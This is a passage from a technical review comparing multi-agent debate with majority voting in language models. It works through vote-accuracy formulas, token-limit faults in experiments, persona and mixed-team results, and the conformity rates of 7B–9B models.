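Clutter distracted the 8B model, but it usually hurt performance less than the examples had helped. With clutter, the model did slightly worse than with no examples only on the hard problems. The examples helped here even though the same Llama model did best without them on MedQA, so it can clearly learn from examples in some tasks.

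Examples that suggest the wrong pattern can do much more damage than irrelevant ones. Qiu and colleagues also gave models 32 examples and had them judge whether sentences were positive or negative. When all the examples were negated sentences such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", with correct labels, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did only mild harm. A single medical case that resembles the question but has a different diagnosis could mislead a model in a similar way. This could explain the poor result with one similar example, but nobody has tested it on MedQA.

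Choosing examples more carefully doesn't reliably help either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested five published selection methods, including one that automatically searches for the best set, on maths problems. None beat a plain step-by-step prompt for Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.2-3B. Examples did help Llama-3.2-1B and two older 7B models, which suggests that they matter more when a model hasn't learned the procedure in training. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B in most settings, so that model seems to ignore its examples more than it is harmed by them.

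Another proposed cause is errors in self-written examples. MedPrompt's filter removes chains that end in a wrong answer but keeps those that reach the right one by luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options. For every three wrong guesses there will be one lucky one, so at accuracy a, the share of lucky guesses among the stored examples is

(1 − a) / 3a.

This gives 8% for a model that is right 81% of the time, as GPT-4 was with a simple prompt, and 19% for one that is right 64% of the time, as Aloe was. A small model would therefore learn from worse examples. But Aloe's own examples raised its MedQA score, so these errors don't necessarily make the technique harmful. They also can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.7 points when given examples that contained no chains.

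The component results are least informative about whether small models follow the instructions, because an example can change the form of an answer as well as its content, and *Small Model Syndrome* doesn't report how many responses its program failed to read under each prompt. For MedGemma-4B, there is evidence that writing out an answer itself lowers the score. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written answer and took the option letter with the highest probability, the model scored 51.8%, more than with any of their prompts.

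## Debate against voting in 23 open models

When a debate beats a single answer, the gain may come entirely from the vote that ends the debate. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on 23 models by comparing each debate with a plain vote over the same number of answers.

### How a vote changes accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample from a model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A vote of three is right when at least two samples are, which happens with probability

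3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

Three votes therefore give 64.8% accuracy, and nine give 73.3%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, nine votes give 26.7%, because voting makes the more common answer win more often, even when it is wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with under half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an arithmetic problem 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. The right answer then wins a vote of nine about 74% of the time. What matters is how many of the errors agree. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, measure this with c, the share of wrong answers that go to the most common wrong one. At accuracy a, the right answer is more common than that wrong one if a is greater than (1 − a) × c, or

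a > c / (1 + c).

If all the model's errors are the same, c is 1 and the model must be right more than 50% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options of a five-choice question, c is 1/4 and the model only has to be right more than 20% of the time.

This threshold applies to each question, so we can't tell from a model's average benchmark score whether voting will help. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Nine votes raise accuracy on the first half to 99.9% but lower it on the second to 9.9%, so the average falls to 54.9%.

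Samples that fail on the same hard questions also contain less information than independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that n votes are worth

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between samples. At a correlation of 0.3, nine votes are worth 2.6 independent ones and 21 votes are worth 3.0. No number of votes is worth more than 3.3.

### Three debaters against nine votes

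Ferreira and colleagues tested models from 0.6B to 109B on five tasks. Four tasks had 100 problems each: arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. In the fifth, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. Each debate had three agents and three rounds, so the control was a vote over nine samples. The table shows the average percentage over all 23 models. The last column shows results for debaters who each played a character, in an experiment described below.

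| Task | One agent | Nine votes | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, by 3.3 to 6.6 points, but it did not beat a vote among nine answers. The two methods were about level on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and voting scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011). Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because debaters had to read roughly ten times as much as voters.

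Biographies can't be put to a majority vote, so in that row the "Nine votes" column pools the claims from nine separate biographies, while the debate column pools the claims from three. Three language models judged each claim against a reference article, and the score is the share of checkable claims that were correct. The researchers say the pooling explains part of the 9-point lead, so that lead is weak evidence about voting.

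### The models up to 9B

These averages include 11 models of 12B or more, most of which had little room to improve. The next table covers the 12 smaller models. Each cell shows the scores for one agent, debate and nine votes, in that order. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 78 / 79 / 80 | 54 / 56 / 60 | 47 / 50 / 60 |
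| LFM2.5 | 1.2B | 70 / 74 / 75 | 45 / 55 / 57 | 55 / 62 / 64 |
| VibeThinker | 1.5B | 94 / 94 / 95 | 58 / 59 / 69 | 57 / 65 / 74 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 46 / 78 / 85 | 17 / 49 / 45 | 26 / 60 / 69 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 84 / 88 / 92 | 52 / 58 / 61 | 60 / 66 / 69 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4B | 94 / 95 / 95 | 73 / 75 / 76 | 73 / 81 / 79 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 43 / 55 / 40 | 40 / 60 / 59 | 49 / 69 / 73 |
| Olmo-3 | 7B | 92 / 93 / 94 | 66 / 69 / 69 | 83 / 83 / 83 |
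| Ministral-3 | 8B | 91 / 94 / 95 | 64 / 79 / 78 | 61 / 72 / 76 |
| Granite-4.1 | 8B | 93 / 94 / 94 | 67 / 77 / 82 | 70 / 81 / 81 |
| LFM2.5 (1B active) | 8B | 89 / 96 / 99 | 61 / 80 / 79 | 71 / 80 / 81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 93 / 97 / 90 | 85 / 89 / 87 | 83 / 88 / 85 |
| *Average* | up to 9B | 80.6 / 86.4 / 86.2 | 56.8 / 67.2 / 68.5 | 61.3 / 71.4 / 74.5 |
| *Average* | 12B to 109B | 95.9 / 96.4 / 96.4 | 84.1 / 86.6 / 85.8 | 85.0 / 85.9 / 87.3 |

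The small models gained far more from debate than the large ones did. They improved by about 6 points on GSM8K and 10 on each of the other two benchmarks, while the large models improved by 0.5 to 2.5. The large models made fewer errors to begin with, but debate also removed a smaller share of them. On CommonsenseQA, for example, it removed 26% of the small models' errors and 6% of the large models'. This contradicts the common claim that debate helps large models but not small ones.

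Voting helped the small models at least as much as debate did, though. In the 36 comparisons in the table, nine votes beat debate 22 times, lost 9 times and tied 5 times. Most of these differences are only a few questions out of 100, too small to mean much for any one model. The three models up to 1.5B seem to have lost the most from debating instead of voting, scoring 5 points lower on MMLU and 7 points lower on CommonsenseQA. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the 12 small models averaged 40.0% with one agent, 48.2% with debate and 51.3% with nine votes.

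The gains over a single agent are probably overstated, because the single agent doesn't seem to have answered only once. According to the paper's appendix, a lone agent is asked to double-check its own answer at the point where a debater would see the other agents' answers. Some of the single-agent scores are also strangely low. Llama-3.2-3B got 17% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 46% on GSM8K, where Srivastava and colleagues measured 73.5%.

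The problem is clearest with Phi-4-mini, which scored 96% alone on the arithmetic task but only 67% with nine votes. On each of the 33 problems where the vote failed, the right answer can have received at most four of the nine votes, so at most 82% of all the sampled answers were right. The 96% must therefore come from different conditions. Still, the 11 small models other than Llama-3.2-3B gained 3 to 8 points from debate, and the comparison between debate and voting doesn't use the single-agent scores.

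### Token limits that tilted the comparison

In Ferreira and colleagues' original runs, debate scored 1.8 points lower than voting, but a technical fault caused almost all of the gap. A model's context window limits the total number of tokens in its prompt and response. Reasoning models write very long responses, and in later rounds each debater's prompt includes the responses of all the others. When the prompt nearly filled the window, the model had no room to answer and returned nothing, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

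This happened to five reasoning models that ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In debates between seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the final answers were empty on three of the tasks. The average deficit of 1.84 points shrank to 0.30 when the researchers left out the affected runs, and to 0.06 when they repeated them with a window of 131,000 tokens. The tables above use the corrected runs. A debate needs a window of at least the number of agents times the number of rounds times the length of a response.

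A different fault favored debate on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where debate seemed to lead voting by 3.2 points, though the lead wasn't statistically significant. The harness identified reasoning models by their names and missed eight of them, so those models got 4,096 tokens for their reasoning instead of 40,960. Many independent samples stopped before reaching an answer. The shorter limit hurt debate less because debaters could start from each other's answers in later rounds. With the full limit, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

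That second fault may also have affected the MMLU-Pro results. All three Qwen3.5 models scored 8 to 11 points lower on that benchmark with nine votes than with one agent, and the paper lists a rerun with the full limit only for GPQA. If the limit cut off their MMLU-Pro samples too, voting's lead on that benchmark should be larger than reported.

Nguyen and colleagues make the cost of reading part of the comparison. They give each agent a fixed window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. With n agents, a question of q tokens, a fixed overhead of c tokens and messages of m tokens, a debater has

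W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question and overhead take 200, and each message takes 300. One of three debaters then has 1,200 tokens left, while one of seven has none. An agent that only votes always has 1,800.

They tested five models of 3B to 12B on four benchmarks, with 980 combinations of window and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. In a stricter paired test, voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%. But many of the windows were very small, and voting's lead shrank from 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens to less than 1 point with 6,000. The 93% therefore mostly reflects how poorly debate does in small windows. In large windows, the two methods perform about equally well, which agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' corrected results.

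### The first exchange and the later rounds

Nearly all of the benefit of debate comes from the first time the agents read each other's answers. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models. After one round, which is a vote without debate, the teams averaged 84.6%. They averaged 87.2% after two rounds, 87.4% after three, 87.5% after four and 87.0% after five. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at 81.0% in the second round and fell to 78.6% by the fifth. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) also reports that most of the improvement comes in the first exchange.

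Even the 2.6-point gain from the first exchange wasn't measured at a matched budget, since two rounds produce six responses and one round produces three. Still, across the study, agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Weak teams gained most, with groups of three weak models rising from 61.5% to 74.2% in the second round before slipping back. By then agents may be adopting the majority's answer, which *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found to be common in 7B and 8B models.

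### Small models that did better with debate

The best evidence for debate comes from *When Debate Helps*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They compared debate between four copies of a model with 20 votes, at what they describe as a matched budget. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 71.6% to 74.8% and that of OLMo-3-7B from 58.2% to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-3B did almost no better with debate than with a vote.

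Most of Qwen3-4B's gain comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which its score rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, its average gain falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. OLMo's gain comes from ten more correct answers in computer science and accounting, while its gains and losses on the other six sets roughly cancel out. The decoding settings also differed between the methods. These results are equally compatible with a small benefit for some models and with no benefit.

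*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested two 8B models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from a text. The models gave a single answer, took a vote of three or held a debate between two agents with a moderator, and each method could use up to 960 tokens per problem.

| Model | Benchmark | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
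|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate won only in the first row, where it used far more of its token allowance than voting did. Its collapse in the third row may again be due to a tight token limit. Each debater had 192 tokens for its opening answer, while each voter had 320 and the single answer had all 960.

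Debate's win on MuSiQue came from the questions on which all three votes differed. On Llama's 74 such questions, debate raised accuracy from 16% to 35%. This makes sense because three different answers give no majority. Hu and colleagues therefore tried voting first and debating only when all three votes differed. That beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both differences could be due to chance.

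According to the summary in *PACE* (2026), Kim and colleagues also found that weaker models gain more from extra agents. In their 260 configurations of agents with tools, extra agents began to reduce performance once the underlying model scored above about 45%. That cutoff doesn't apply to debate on school arithmetic, where the small models Ferreira and colleagues tested averaged over 80% on GSM8K with one agent and still improved with more.

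### Giving each debater a character

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an obvious way to improve debate is to make the copies differ. Ferreira and colleagues did this with personas, short descriptions placed before the problem. They wrote 50 extreme personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a nihilistic cryptographer.

To measure how different the personas in a team were, they used each model's own internal representation of the descriptions. Each persona becomes a vector of length 1, and the researchers put the similarities between all the vectors into a matrix and took its determinant. For two personas with similarity s, this is

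1 − s²,

which is 0 for identical personas and 1 for unrelated ones. For three, it is the square of the volume that the vectors span. The researchers calculated it for all 19,600 possible trios and picked 11 for each model, from the most alike to the most different.

Both the most similar and the most different trios of personas did worse on average than debaters without personas. The most similar trios lost 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly as the personas became more different, with a gain of 2.9 points on MMLU from the most similar trios to the most different. These results contradict the prediction that the most different trios would do best because diversity drives the benefit of debate, and also the prediction that the most similar trios would do best because diversity makes it harder for the agents to understand one another.

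Most of this loss came from the small models. With the most different personas, the 12 models up to 9B lost 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on MMLU and 6.4 on CommonsenseQA, while the 11 larger ones lost 0.6, 0 and 2.3. Ministral-3-8B, which fell from 72% to 39% on CommonsenseQA, accounts for nearly half of the small models' loss on that benchmark.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing any character uses up capacity that a small model needs for the problem. As support, they report that stronger models lost less and that the length of a character's description hardly mattered. Diverse personas would then do less damage than similar ones, because their errors differ and a vote can remove some of them. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't measure capacity.

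A simpler explanation is that the models followed their persona instructions. One persona is an infant who can't yet speak and understands only basic sensations, and another is a skeptic who always argues against the majority. A model that plays either one well should give bad answers. The personas' individual effects differed by as much as 21 points, which fits this explanation at least as well. The most similar trios may also have done poorly because of their particular characters, most of whom judge everything by a single measure, and not because they were similar. The researchers also wrote 50 ordinary professional personas but used them only for early calibration, so the results offer little evidence about a role such as "a careful maths teacher".

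Sampling the votes at different temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, a milder way to add variety, changed accuracy by less than half a point on average.

### Teams of different models

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Each method used about six calls per problem. Debate did poorly with copies of a single model, and they considered mixing different models the most promising way to improve it. Different models should make more varied mistakes than copies of one model.

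They compared each method with a single step-by-step prompt, which needs one call. No debate method was significantly better in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting was an even harder baseline to beat. With GPT-4o-mini, the original debate method scored 94.9% on GSM8K, compared with 93.6% for the step-by-step prompt and 95.7% for voting. On MMLU, it scored 74.7%, below the step-by-step prompt's 80.7%.

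Earlier papers reported better results for debate partly because many of them compared it with a direct question. Zhang and colleagues reproduced that advantage with GPT-4o-mini, where the debate methods beat a direct question in 34 of 45 comparisons. But on MMLU, adding "Let's think step by step" to the direct question raised the score by 15 points without any debate.

All the debate methods improved when Zhang and colleagues picked each agent's model at random from a varied set. A vote among different models could benefit from the same variety, so this result alone doesn't show that the agents learned from each other. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by comparing each mixed team with a vote over independent samples from the same models in the same proportions. The table gives the average over the four tasks with checkable answers.

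| Team | Teams tested | Debate (%) | Votes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 |
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 |

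Across three-model teams, debate trailed voting by 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and the gap was almost the same (0.93) on a second set of problems. The gap is small, but debate takes more compute, so it would have to beat voting to be worthwhile. Debate compared best with voting in teams of three strong models, where it led by 0.4 points, and worst in teams of one middling and two weak models, where it trailed by 2.9.

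Debate clearly beat voting in only one combination of team type and task. Four-model teams with the weakest member duplicated scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU when they debated than in matched votes, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.6. The table has 20 such comparisons, covering five team types on four tasks, and about one in 20 would give a clear result by chance even if the methods were equally good. The same teams did significantly worse on GSM8K when they debated than when they voted.

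Mixing models was still useful. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by 10 points or more. In those cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points over the best member and voting gained 16.4. Both figures depend on the doubtful single-agent scores, but voting's lead over debate does not. Someone with several small models would do better to ask each one and count the answers than to have them debate.

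The strength of a team's members matters more than their variety. In debate, teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% and teams of three weak models averaged 75.6%, while mixed teams fell in between. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites a related finding that combining several outputs from one strong model, a method called Self-MoA, could beat combining outputs from different models.

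Giving better models more weight in the vote increased its lead over three-model debates from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The choice of weights takes some care. A common formula gives a model with accuracy p the weight log(p / (1 − p)), which is negative below 50%, so a vote from such a model counts against the answer it chose. With five options, however, a model that is right 40% of the time is twice as good as guessing, and its vote should count in the answer's favor. For K options the weight should be

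log(p(K − 1) / (1 − p)),

which is positive whenever the model does better than chance. With the two-option formula, voting lost its lead over debate, and with the corrected one it regained it.

All of these comparisons depend on answers that software can count. Zhang and colleagues give no voting scores for HumanEval and MBPP because two correct programs rarely have the same text. On HumanEval, the debate method AgentVerse raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.1% with a step-by-step prompt to 85.6%, while the other four debate methods lowered it.

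## What happens inside debates between 7B to 9B models

Debate and voting performed about equally in the comparison of 23 models. Either the reasoning that debaters exchange changes few answers, or it corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. Studies that follow individual agents from round to round also found that debate can make each agent slightly more accurate but the team less accurate, because the agents' errors become more alike.

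### A model of debate in which nobody learns

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change each agent's expected chance of being right. In their model, an agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. (In the full version, the agent first draws the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which doesn't change the averages.) After each round, the agent counts the answers it has read, including its own, and adds each count to that answer's weight.

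Suppose an agent's weights add up to S and the right answer has a share p of them. The agent reads n answers, C of them right, so the new share is

(pS + C) / (S + n).

If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of C is np, and the expected new share is (pS + np) / (S + n) = p. The sequence of shares is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value.

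For example, suppose five identical agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers are right, and the right answer's share of the weight becomes (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 60%. The share rises to 70% if four are right and falls to 50% if only two are, but the average across debates stays at 60%.

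The theorem covers each agent's accuracy but not the accuracy of the team's vote, which falls slightly in this example, from 68.3% for the five first answers to 66.7% after one exchange. The exchange gives all five agents the same new weights, so an unlucky first round makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, which read only their neighbors, may not. Even when this condition fails, debate may not help. If the agents differ but all read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly, the group's average belief still stays constant in expectation.

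For a debate to be useful, right answers must add more weight than wrong ones, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. If right answers counted double in the example, three right and two wrong ones would raise the share from 60% to 9/13, or 69%. An agent would have to be able to tell from a peer's reasoning that the answer is more likely to be right. The model also leaves out fresh work on the problem between rounds, which can raise accuracy too, but an agent doesn't need peers for that.

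### The theorem against the data

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They used two sets of maths problems (arithmetic and GSM8K) and five sets covering medicine, formal logic, everyday situations, common sense and judging which of two replies is better. The table compares a vote over the five first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, which requires three times as many answers.

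| Model | Questions | One answer (%) | Vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | two maths sets | 84.3 | 96.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | five other sets | 67.2 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | two maths sets | 73.6 | 88.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | five other sets | 57.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 |

Voting did clearly better than debate in mathematics. On the other sets, Qwen did slightly better with debate and Llama slightly better with voting, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

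As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy barely changes from round to round. But their series seems to start after the first exchange, which would leave out the largest change, a drop in accuracy. A single Qwen agent solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, whereas the series starts at 54.0% and ends at 49.4%. On GSM8K, a single agent solved 87.1%, whereas the series starts at 77.4%. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may have contributed to the drop, since a debater might discuss several solutions before giving its own.

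The theorem fits the other five sets better. The first exchange changed Qwen's accuracy on them by less than 2 points, but its accuracy on formal logic then fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over four more rounds. In a more direct test, the researchers reran single rounds of debate on formal logic five times each. In all six cases, the average accuracy after the round was within 2.3 points of the accuracy before it.

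The method a program uses to extract final answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in curly brackets, voting beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction method from an influential earlier debate paper, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of debate's reported advantage may therefore come from debaters writing answers that are easier to extract.

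They also tried to give correct answers more influence. In one variant, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these changes raised Qwen's average over all seven sets from about 71% to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% from a plain vote. A third variant, in which an agent kept any correct answer, raised the average to 82.9%. That variant needs the answer key, so it shows how much a reliable checker could add to a debate.

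### Revision with and without peers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna tested whether the benefit of debate comes from peers or just from a second attempt. They ran three-round debates between ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Before the second and third rounds, each agent read short versions of the other nine agents' reasoning.

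The study had two controls with the same number of agents and rounds as the debates. In self-revision, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the other control, each agent saw its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without giving relevant help. Both controls also ended in a vote.

GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger, less familiar numbers. MMLU-Hard is a set of 100 questions on university physics and mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen was tested on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems and the other models on 100, with three runs of each.

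| Model | Benchmark | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Self-revision (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
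| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than self-revision in all six rows and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens were again input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debaters read about five times as many tokens as agents revising alone, but wrote almost the same number.

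The most precise result is for Qwen on GSM-Hard, where debate more than doubled the score of a single answer. Debate also scored higher than any vote over the first-round answers could have, because at least one of the ten agents was right on only 39.7% of the problems in that round. But self-revision and reading about unrelated problems both did slightly better than debate, so the gain did not come from the peers' solutions.

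The likely reason is that the revised answers were longer. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning, and a first call to Qwen used 207 tokens including the prompt. The table's token counts seem to cover only the last round, since Ministral's chat format adds about 500 tokens per call and its self-revision prompts exceed Qwen's by about ten times that. If so, Qwen's revised answers averaged 234 tokens without the prompt, which left much more room for reasoning steps.

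The smaller differences are less certain. Bertalanič and Fortuna's significance tests treat three runs on the same questions as if they were runs on different questions, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Even so, none of Llama's differences between debate and self-revision were significant. When they raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen's debate score on MMLU-Hard went from 6 points below self-revision to 1.7 points above it.

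### Better agents, worse votes

The individual agents' scores show where debate loses its advantage. The table gives the agents' average individual accuracy in the last round of debate on GSM-Hard, followed by the accuracy of the team's vote.

| Model | Debate | Self-revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 → 58.8 | 54.0 → 61.0 | 55.1 → 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 → 39.3 | 32.2 → 41.0 | 26.2 → 40.3 |
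| Ministral-3-8B | 14.4 → 20.7 | 37.3 → 48.3 | 25.3 → 31.3 |

Debating with peers made a Qwen agent 2 points more accurate than revising alone did, and a Llama agent nearly 5 points more accurate. But voting then added less than 3 points to the debaters' accuracy, compared with 7 to 9 points for agents that had revised alone.

The debaters agreed too much for the vote to correct many errors. On average, 83.5% of a Qwen team gave the same answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-revision. The same effect appears in the example with weights of 3 and 2, where an exchange lowered the vote's accuracy without changing any agent's. So studies can reach different conclusions about debate because some measure the accuracy of the agents and others that of the team.

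On MMLU-Hard, however, Qwen and Ministral agents were 2 to 5 points less accurate after debating than after revising alone, so the exchange itself did some harm.

### Ministral and the 350-token limit

With debate, Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 24.7% to 20.7%, while self-revision reached 48.3%. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the drop to "contextual fragility", meaning that a longer prompt disrupts correct reasoning. In 100 of the 300 problem runs, self-revision succeeded and debate failed. In 56 of those 100, most of the ten agents had been right before the debate began.

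A token limit probably explains much of the fall. Each answer on GSM-Hard could have at most 350 tokens. If the token counts cover one round, Ministral's debaters wrote 3,384 tokens in the last round, an average of 338 per agent, so most answers must have been at or near the limit. Agents revising alone averaged 253 tokens.

The researchers found this problem with Ministral on MMLU-Hard. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2% of its answers in the last round of debate were unreadable, and debate trailed self-revision by 26.3 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated the unreadable answers and shrank the gap to 3.3 points. The researchers report hardly any unreadable answers on GSM-Hard, but a program that accepts any number it finds could have read a wrong answer from an unfinished calculation. Rerunning GSM-Hard with a limit of 1,024 tokens would show how much of the fall remains.

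### How errors and corrections balance

Two rates describe how debate changes the agents' answers. Let v be the share of right agents who switch to a wrong answer in a round, and r the share of wrong agents who switch to the right one. If a share x of agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

x(1 − v) + (1 − x)r.

The share stops changing when the losses, vx, equal the gains, r(1 − x). Solving for x gives

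x = r / (r + v).

Debate raises the agents' accuracy if they start below this level and lowers it if they start above it. Strong agents therefore need a very low v to benefit. The table compares this level with the share of agents that were actually right in the last round.

| Model | Benchmark | v (%) | r (%) | r / (r + v) (%) | Agents right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73.2 | 56.1 |
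| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 21.4 | 15.8 | 42.5 | 43.8 |

The formula is accurate to within about 5 points in five of the six rows. The exception is Qwen on GSM-Hard, where it gives 73%, but only 56.1% of the agents were right and the team's vote scored 58.8%.

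One reason is that two exchanges were too few. After each exchange, a fraction 1 − r − v of the distance to the final level remains. This fraction is 19% for Ministral, which reaches that level almost at once, but 74% for Qwen. At these rates, Qwen's agents would rise from 25.6% to only 47% after two exchanges. They did better, so r must have been higher in the first exchange than in the last.

More rounds probably wouldn't have taken Qwen to 73% either. The formula treats all wrong agents as equally likely to recover, but on 35.5% of the problems none of the ten agents had the right answer in the last round, so there was no right answer to copy. As the agents solve the easier problems, a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are on problems the model can't solve, and r falls.

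The rates also include changes that peers didn't cause. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents abandoned right answers at a rate of 6.9% in debate, 6.2% in self-revision and 7.1% after reading about unrelated problems, so nearly all of the losses in debate would have happened without peer pressure.

### What the conformity rates measure

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's poor results on conformity, which they also call sycophancy. They measure how often an agent gives its peers' most common answer from the previous round. They also report how often at least one agent had the right answer but the group voted for a wrong one.

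| Model | Benchmark | Matched the peers' majority (%) | Right answer present but outvoted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 73.4 | 5.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 58.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 85.5 | 13.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 80.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 70.2 | 24.3 |

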